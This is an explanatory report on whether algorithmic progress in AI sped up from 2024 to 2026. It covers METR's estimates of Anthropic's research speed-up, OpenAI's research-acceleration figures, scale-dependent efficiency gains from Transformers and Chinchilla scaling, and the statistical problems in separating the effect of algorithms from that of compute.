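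In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

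Two more figures were published in autumn, at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes more of the unreleased models. It is very close to the lowest ratio from April, which was for a break in November 2025. The ratio stayed near 1.9 as more models from after that break were added, which is better evidence of a lasting change than any of the April figures.

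Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration that either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The statement is therefore largely a forecast and adds little to the measurements.

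### A faster frontier or one developer catching up

Anthropic could have accelerated without any change in the pace of the field. Naam argues that much of its public speed-up came from catching up with the leaders. In October 2025, Anthropic's best model was about 4 ECI points behind OpenAI's best, according to Epoch AI's scores. If Anthropic had kept gaining 15.5 points a year and also closed that gap within a year, it would have gained 19.5 points, about 1.25 times its old rate. Catching up could therefore explain a meaningful part of a 1.9-fold speed-up, but not most of it.

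METR tested this more directly by including models from all developers, which lowered its estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the difference. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an exaggeration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, and the rival models' scores would be misleading instead.

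The change looks smaller in OpenAI's figures. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, tracks three outputs of the company's research: lines of code changed, experiments run, and scores on its own version of the ECI. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that scores on this index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The difference could be even smaller, since the two indexes may not have exactly the same scale.

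Counts of code and experiments measure activity, and a laboratory could produce much more of both without finding better methods any sooner. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such increases do not establish faster scientific progress. OpenAI made much the same point in September, in an earlier report with the same main title, which said it expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

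The evidence for a speedup in 2024 covers the whole field, while the evidence for another in late 2025 is strong for one developer and weak for the rest.

### AI assistance as a cause

METR estimates that by October 2026 about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI, though it calls this number very uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, then without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

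AI coding tools may have sped up progress by letting researchers test more ideas. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more once AI was writing the code. But another employee thought hiring had probably been the biggest factor. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The speed-up would still be real whether the extra work came from people or machines.

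Employees' estimates of the effect are much larger. Anthropic staff said in informal polls on the company's messaging system that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. It had earlier criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and it noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

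Even an accurate estimate of personal productivity gains would not tell us the gain for the whole company. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa gave the example of researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If that other work is a strict bottleneck, instant coding would at most double their output. Experiments also have to wait for computers, and trying more ideas helps less if the additional ideas are worse.

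A survey of 101 research employees at OpenAI gives a smaller figure. OpenAI asked what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents (AI systems that write and run code largely on their own). The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. Suppose compute has two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third, as in the earlier estimate that compute limits the returns to AI research. Losing 40% of the staff would then cut research input by 16%, and losing 30% of the compute would cut it by 21%. To offset those losses, agents would have to raise research input by about 19% to 27%. This estimate is rough and based on opinions, but it's far below 12-fold and well below a doubling.

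Agents are improving quickly. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

Most of the ideas still come from people, and for now AI seems to speed up research mostly by making ideas easier to try. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited every core idea to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested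 a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the core ideas.

### From capability gains to algorithms

Suppose the index really is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assume. Growth in the score is then

$$s = k\,(g_C + g_E)$$

where $s$ is points a year, $g_C$ and $g_E$ are the logarithmic growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and $k$ converts growth in effective compute into points. A faster rise in $s$ could come from any of the three terms on the right.

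If $k$ and $g_C$ have not changed, algorithms must account for the whole increase, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the score did. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. For the score to rise twice as fast, effective compute must grow by 15², or 225-fold, a year. Compute still contributes a factor of 5, so efficiency must grow 45-fold.

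| Score growth compared with before | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3-fold |
| 1.3 | 7-fold |
| 1.85 | 30-fold |
| 3.1 | about 890-fold |

The last three rows correspond to Epoch AI's interval and central estimate for the 2024 speed-up. The figure in the bottom row is not believable as a gain in training efficiency, and even 30-fold is well above Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year. The method gives still larger numbers for Anthropic, because METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and efficiency may already have been growing more than threefold a year by then.

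The most likely explanation is that $k$ is not constant. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can raise benchmark scores in those fields a lot with little compute, without raising other scores as much. Inference compute, which the formula leaves out, also raises scores. Developers may also have focused more on the skills the indexes test. Each of these reduces the share of the speed-up that can be attributed to general training efficiency, although better reinforcement learning is still an algorithmic improvement.

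METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which gives some support to the assumption about $g_C$ in that case. Compute could still be a cause of the 2024 speed-up across the field.

More direct evidence exists, but little of it is public. METR saw historical data on Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, which would bear on the question without conversion from benchmark scores. Anthropic had METR redact its detailed description of the data. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models (models before post-training) over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. This measure avoids the effects of post-training and long answers, but perplexity also falls when a developer uses more compute, so outsiders would need each model's training compute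 to work out how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

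## The case that there is no single rate

Gundlach and colleagues dispute that algorithmic efficiency has a single rate of growth, an assumption behind both the steady and the accelerating accounts of progress. They attribute most of the gain since 2012 to two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger.

### Individual improvements in a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which researchers replace or remove one component of a model and see how much worse it does. They swapped components of a small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older alternatives and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a level all of them could reach.

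| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling of the network's internal values) before each step | Normalisation after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
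| Later learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | Below 1.05 |

Most of these gains are small. The papers that first proposed such methods tended to report larger gains than later papers that compared the same methods with others.

The combined gain from several improvements can also be smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built an old-style Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. The modern Transformer was also 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading earlier design for language, compared with a predicted 21.7 times.

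Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the four Transformer components, since both calculations give a gain of about sixfold for the step from the LSTM to the old-style Transformer. This is likely because the parts of each version suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original one. The combined gain is also uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while a comparison of individual training curves gives 2.7.

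Some innovations were too hard to test in such small models. For mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token, Gundlach and colleagues took a gain of about twofold from the literature. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, while Ho and colleagues had extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain from published models.

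### A gain that grows with compute

Individual improvements that are worth little in small models might be worth more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training modern Transformers, old-style Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They fitted a scaling law with a loss floor of 1.9 to the best loss each design reached for a given amount of compute.

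The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the old-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers therefore improve with compute at nearly the same pace, while the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. In the paper's first version, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 26-fold at a loss of 4.4, a lower loss that takes more compute to reach.

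The growth of the gain follows from the two scaling laws. Suppose that the loss above the floor is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $a'C^{-\alpha'}$ for the new one. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new method needs only $C/f(C)$ to reach the same loss, where $f(C)$ is the compute-equivalent gain. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$a\,C^{-\alpha} = a'\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\alpha'}$$

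and solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain 1.9-fold. For the two Transformers, the same increase raises it only 1.1-fold. Over five tenfold increases, the first gain grows 25-fold and the second 1.6-fold.

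Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of the measured gain:

$$\frac{d\ln f}{dt} = \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha'}\right)\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

Measured progress therefore continues for as long as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything, and it accelerates if compute growth accelerates.

For example, suppose that every developer switches from LSTMs to Transformers and then makes no further algorithmic changes. Compute doubles every year for four years and then quadruples every year for another four. The measured gain grows $2^{0.28}$, or 1.21-fold, a year in the first period and $4^{0.28}$, or 1.47-fold, a year in the second, so its doubling time falls from 43 months to about 21. On a logarithmic chart, this would look like a trend break, although the algorithm is the same in all eight years.

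In these formulas, $C$ is the compute of the old method. If $C$ is instead the compute of the new method, the power becomes $\alpha'/\alpha - 1$, or about 0.39. The yearly gains in the example are then 1.31-fold and 1.71-fold, and the logarithmic rate still doubles.

The same reasoning weakens the case for steady progress. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a single scale-dependent improvement produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A steady measured rate could therefore reflect steady growth in compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

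### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Until 2022, many followed a rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which favoured larger models. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much training text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that developers should increase both equally, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to using small test models and not counting all of those models' parameters.

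Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers waste by following Kaplan's rule, assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. They did not train models to measure the change. By their formula, switching reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹ and 7.3 at 10²³. Kaplan's rule was therefore nearly optimal at some of the scales where people first used it, and wasted much compute only as training runs grew. Ho and colleagues had estimated a two- to fourfold gain at the scale of the largest models of their time.

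The gain over Kaplan's rule does not follow a simple power of compute, so the measured rate of progress can change even when compute grows steadily. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, it takes about 3.2 years to go from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and another 3.2 to reach 10²³. The gain would grow by about 21% a year in the first period and 53% a year in the second. A researcher measuring progress against models built by Kaplan's rule would see a marked acceleration, again without any new algorithm.

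### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues combine the experiments, the Chinchilla calculation and the literature estimate for mixture-of-experts models to reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Because gains multiply, a logarithmic scale is the natural way to divide the credit. On that scale, 88% of the gain comes from switching to the Transformer and changing the balance between model size and data. The other 12% is a factor of about 2.7, the product of a 1.33-fold gain from Transformer refinements and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models.

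The total works out to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with almost threefold in the extrapolation by Ho and colleagues. The first version of the reconstruction gave a total of 6,930-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues still report in the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference. The revised total leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, twice as much as before. The larger gap may be an improvement. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, found it puzzling that the first version accounted for so much of the older estimate when it left out innovations that must have contributed something.

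Progress looks much slower at a fixed scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares two totals for 2017 to 2025 from the paper's first version. The gain is 21,400-fold if compute follows leading developers' growing budgets, which means efficiency doubles about every 7 months. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold and the doubling time is about 13 months. The same 155-fold gain came to 1.58-fold a year when spread over 2012 to 2023.

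### How the reference changes the rate

The measured rate of progress depends as much on the older method used for comparison as on the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so growth relative to that baseline is 0% a year.

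The 63% is approximate. With the revised exponents and compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the formula gives 49% if $C$ is the LSTM's compute and 75% if it is the Transformer's. But the difference between the two references does not depend on the exact number. A forecaster could be sure that efficiency relative to LSTMs will keep rising and still have no reason to expect improvement over today's methods.

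The figure of 0% rests on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models give the same gain at every scale, which may not be true. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

A reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research team's post about the paper, also thought twofold was too low. The reader cited experiments showing a threefold gain when the model uses one-eighth of its experts for each token, and a sixfold gain when it uses one thirty-second. These models need more training text per active parameter than dense ones, so training both the same way understates their advantage. If the reader is right, the series would show some growth against dense Transformers too, and scale-dependent changes would explain even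 more of the total.

### Estimates of the Transformer's gain

Scale and reference point also help explain why estimates of the Transformer's gain differ so much. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the losses of 103 Transformers and 127 other language models.

| Source | Scale | Gain |
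|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 6.6 (95% interval 3.2 to 28.2) |
| Ho and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, modern Transformer | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Largest models of 2017, extrapolated | 77 |

The estimates by Ho and colleagues hardly change between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP because their formula allows little variation with scale. It uses the same scaling exponents for all designs and assumes that a Transformer lowers the loss above the floor by the same percentage at every scale, 4.6% in the best fit. Gundlach and colleagues let the exponents differ, and the gain they estimate grows roughly tenfold between the small experiments and the scale of 2017.

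Transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages, and Ho and colleagues did not control for text length. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so they may have underestimated the gain for models that read much longer texts.

Some independent evidence suggests that the Transformer scales better. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found a steeper exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. But they also cite a 2022 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that several designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, differed little in how they improved with more data. The difference in exponents is the most important number in the reconstruction, and few researchers have measured it.

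### Progress as rare jumps

Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement between rare transitions, a pattern that is clearest when compute is held fixed. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, mixture-of-experts models, the Chinchilla change and the refinements made after the Transformer together add less than a threefold gain. The Transformer therefore accounts for most of the 155-fold gain at that scale, with a jump of roughly 50-fold.

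The older data are too sparse to show whether progress was equally slow before the step. When Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to models other than Transformers, their central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, close to the result for all models. That would mean substantial progress without the Transformer, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency fell, so the result is inconclusive.

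A large jump may also be hard to recognise at first. In Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, growth in compute helps researchers find new methods as well as increasing the payoff from known ones. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

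Faster growth in compute could therefore speed up measured progress by increasing the gains from old discoveries and by leading to new ones sooner. Only the second is a real increase in the rate of discovery, but both would look the same on a chart of efficiency against time.

### Small runs and a long extrapolation

The main weakness of the argument is that the experiments were far smaller than the models they are supposed to explain. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who co-led the study that produced the 22,000-fold estimate, points out that the LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The revised paper includes larger LSTMs, up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, but still extrapolates over several orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The LSTM's curve could bend in either direction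 well beyond the range of the experiments.

To test how much the total gain depends on the difference between the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A less realistic method, which also changes the losses within the measured range, gave totals from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the 3,360-fold figure.

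The statistical error in the exponents is only about 0.001. A greater risk is that the LSTMs were poorly tuned, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried adding a second layer, which made the LSTMs worse. Other settings might still reduce the gap with Transformers. Researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent far inferior for training Transformers, until they found settings that made it competitive.

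The experiments leave out improvements in training data. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so models trained on different collections are hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that reported a tenfold gain from one newer collection, though most common web collections in it were within a factor of three of each other. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported a 12-fold gain from newer text, which also suggests that the omission matters. Newer recipes in the same experiment gave a 3.7-fold gain, well above the 1.33-fold gain from the four Transformer refinements. Patel and Han covered more changes and measured benchmark scores instead of loss, so the results don't directly conflict, but the ablations may well have missed useful improvements.

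Gains from data may also depend on scale, though not always in the same direction. Forethought cites a paper whose results suggest that filtering data helps small training runs but becomes harmful with enough compute. The effect in the formula for $f(C)$ would then be reversed, and growing budgets would make measured progress slower. Patel and Han suggest that small tests can also mislead because many changes to model design mainly made more compute usable, by keeping large training runs stable or within memory limits. Such changes do little for a small model that was already stable.

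The study also stops in the first half of 2023. A reader of Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed many later or untested methods from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including the Muon optimizer and new forms of attention (how a Transformer relates tokens to one another). One of the study's authors replied that these were important but outside its period.

It doesn't cover reasoning models either. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind them probably works better at larger scale, because a model must already solve some problems before training can reward its successes. But nobody has measured how the gain from this training grows with compute. The argument may therefore explain the measured progress up to 2023, but it provides much less evidence about whether progress sped up in 2024.

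### Why an average rate may still be useful

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts much of the criticism. He concludes that almost all existing estimates of the rate, including his own, were misleading because they attributed gains from better data and growing compute to a stream of new algorithms. He had already warned in his 2024 paper that extrapolating its rate ignored scale dependence. He still defends the rough claim that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year.

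His main reason is that different methods all allow for fast progress, though each is unreliable. The scale-dependent account doesn't contradict this. Its first version implied a gain of 2.23-fold a year at the frontier, which is lower than Ho's best guess of 10-fold but still rapid. He thinks the paper may explain why estimates came out so high.

An average rate of progress at the frontier can be useful even without a correct explanation for it. Leading developers increased their compute year after year, so they did benefit from the efficiency gains that came with larger training runs. A forecaster who expects compute budgets to keep growing at the old pace can extend the average without knowing how much of it came from new ideas. But the average would be a misleading guide to what happens if compute stops growing, or to how quickly small developers with fixed budgets will improve.

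Ho also doubts that scale dependence can explain the most recent progress. In February 2026 he observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A gain that depends on larger training runs can't grow if the runs stay about the same size, so he thought better data was the more likely cause.

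## Can the effect of algorithms be separated from that of compute?

A model's capability score can rise because its developer used more training compute, used that compute more efficiently through better algorithms, or let the model use more compute on each answer. To tell whether algorithmic progress has sped up, researchers must estimate the other two contributions and subtract them. Any error in those estimates will look like a change in algorithms.

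### Three explanations of one doubled slope

For reasoning models, the relation between a capability index and effective compute needs an extra term for inference compute:

$$s = k\,(g_C + g_E) + m\,g_I$$

Here $s$ is growth in points a year, and $g_C$, $g_E$ and $g_I$ are the yearly growth, in powers of ten, of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute per answer. A tenfold rise in effective compute adds $k$ points, and a tenfold rise in inference compute adds $m$.

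Suppose an index rises 7 points a year while training compute grows fivefold, efficiency grows threefold and answers stay the same length. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 powers of ten, so $k$ is about 6. If the index starts to rise 14 points a year and $k$ stays the same, several histories fit equally well:

| Cause of the doubled slope | Training compute, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Inference compute per answer, yearly growth |
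|---|---|---|---|
| None (old slope) | 5-fold | 3-fold | None |
| Algorithms alone | 5-fold | 45-fold | None |
| Training compute alone | 75-fold | 3-fold | None |
| Longer answers alone, if $m = 7$ | 5-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Faster algorithmic progress and faster growth in compute would look the same on a chart of scores, so only separate evidence on compute can distinguish them.

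That evidence does rule out training compute as the only cause. If training compute grew 75-fold a year, it would grow about 5,600-fold in two years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the top five language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, which would leave less than a twofold increase for all the other years combined.

### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports 4.4-fold annual growth for notable models of all kinds over that period. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth, with a 90% interval from four to six. Because the second figure covers a narrower and more expensive group of models, the difference is poor evidence that growth sped up.

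There is also no sign that growth in training compute rose in 2024, and some observers think it slowed. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the scaling of pre-training had stalled by late 2024, and Anson Ho at Epoch AI saw little growth in training compute over the year to February 2026. If growth did slow, more of the progress would have to come from the other terms. In the example above, if training compute grew only twofold a year, efficiency would have to grow 112-fold instead of 45-fold to produce the doubled slope.

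Compute can grow unevenly even when spending grows steadily. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, which agrees well with the measured trend. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Developers whose budgets grew steadily could therefore have increased their compute faster from late 2024 on.

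Compute figures for 2025 and 2026 are much less reliable because developers seldom disclose the training compute of their leading models. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but there is no public estimate of a run that large.

Spending gives a rough estimate of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Allowing for better chips, that might mean compute has been growing about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. But these totals include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, so a developer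 could double its spending without enlarging its biggest training run.

Compute growth at these companies also depends on their taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that once the leading companies hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. Anyone who assumed that their compute was still growing at the old rate would then underestimate algorithmic progress.

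### Why regressions mix the two

Researchers can try to avoid the subtraction by fitting one formula to many models, with separate terms for compute and date. But compute and date rise together. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of better algorithms and larger training runs are hard to separate because developers introduced both at the same time.

Suppose that the loss above the floor, $L$, follows

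$$\ln L = b - \alpha \ln C - \gamma t$$

where $\alpha$ is the effect of compute and $\gamma$ the effect of better algorithms in each year. Efficiency then grows at the rate $\gamma/\alpha$. If compute grows at a rate $g$, apart from differences $u$ between models of the same date, then $\ln C = c + gt + u$ and

$$\ln L = \text{constant} - (\alpha g + \gamma)\,t - \alpha u$$

The trend over time reveals only the sum $R = \alpha g + \gamma$. To split it, the regression has to learn $\alpha$ from the differences $u$, that is, from models that used unusually much or little compute for their date. The growth rate of efficiency is then

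$$g_E = \frac{R}{\alpha} - g$$

A small error in $\alpha$ causes a large error in the estimated growth of efficiency. Suppose $R = 0.16$ a year and compute grows fivefold a year, so that $g = 1.61$. If $\alpha$ is 0.04, efficiency grows 11-fold a year. At 0.05 it grows about fivefold, and at 0.08 only 1.5-fold. All three values reproduce the same average fall in loss over time.

More data would not help much if the new models had typical amounts of compute for their dates. The most useful models are those with unusual amounts, such as a small model trained with the latest methods or a very large one trained with old methods, but few developers spend a large budget on old methods. If some improvements work better at larger scale, the regression's estimate of the effect of time also includes part of the gain from growing compute.

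### Whitfill's objection

The regression also needs the differences $u$ to be unrelated to the quality of each developer's algorithms. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that they probably are related, because developers can use small experiments to see how good their algorithms are before deciding how much compute to use.

Whitfill simplifies the scaling law of Ho and colleagues by ignoring the limits from model size and the loss floor, which leaves only the amount of training data $D$:

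$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,(Y-Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which a developer's algorithms are better than average for the year. The regression has no measure of $\varepsilon$, so it attributes the effect of $\varepsilon$ to the variables correlated with it.

Skilled companies tend to be good at both algorithms and data collection, so the developers with the best algorithms may also use the most data. In that case, the regression attributes some of the effect of algorithms to data, which overestimates $\beta$ and underestimates the rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. But a developer with better algorithms may also need less data to beat its rivals and choose to use less. The regression then underestimates $\beta$ and overestimates progress. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is larger.

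To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated models using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, and so avoid the selection problem, put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression put it at about 0.04. Dividing the same yearly improvement by an exponent nine times as large makes progress nine times slower, so effective data would grow about 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

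Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill as arguing that the correction may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. But in a summary of the note, *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, Whitfill calls the ninefold figure speculative and the evidence for it weak. The two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

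The algebra suggests that selection cannot explain the whole gap. In Whitfill's simplified model, selection changes how the regression divides the fall in loss between data and algorithms, but not the total fall. If compute grew 4.4-fold a year and developers followed Kaplan's rule, data grew about 1.5-fold a year. With Ho and colleagues' values for $\beta$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$, the log of the loss then fell by about 0.052 a year. If the exponent on data were 0.37, more data alone would have lowered it by about 0.15 a year, so algorithms would have had to get worse every year to offset the difference.

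This only partly supports the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which could be badly wrong even if $\beta$ is far from 0.37. If $\beta$ were about 0.13, growth in data would account for the entire fall in loss and the estimated progress would be zero.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still relies on the agreement between different approaches, but Whitfill's argument applies to nearly every estimate based on published models, so those approaches may share the same error. Retraining experiments avoid this error, and those that cover several years at small scale show progress of only about 1.6-fold a year. This could be because the other estimates are too high, or because many improvements work better in large models.

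A bias of constant size would affect the estimated level of progress more than it would affect comparisons between periods. Those comparisons become unreliable if the bias changes over time. For example, if efficient developers with small budgets became more common after 2023, the regression could show an acceleration even though algorithms were improving no faster.

### Reinforcement learning from a low base

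A large increase in one part of training compute can barely show in the total. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models added about 1% to training compute. If a developer then scaled reinforcement learning until it used as much compute as pre-training, its compute would grow 100-fold, but the total would only double. If scores rose sharply, someone looking only at total compute would attribute almost all of the rise to better algorithms.

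The gains from reasoning models are partly algorithmic, because researchers had to find out how to make reinforcement learning work on long chains of reasoning. The 100-fold increase that followed was in compute. It was cheap because compute started so low, so an increase like it can happen only once.

*METR Time Horizons* calculates that if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven months for two years, this temporary effect would make them about ten times as long as on the old trend, or put them roughly two years ahead of it. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the lasting effect at less than a year, and estimates that reinforcement learning had already almost caught up with pre-training in Grok 4.

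If that estimate is right, progress should have begun to slow after the middle of 2025, but the ECI shows no slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described growth since the first reasoning models as a straight line. This is evidence against the low starting base as a full explanation, but it isn't decisive, because *METR Time Horizons* allows for the slowdown to come as late as 2027. Another cause, such as AI assistance with research, could also have kept progress from slowing as the effect of the low base faded.

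### Longer answers

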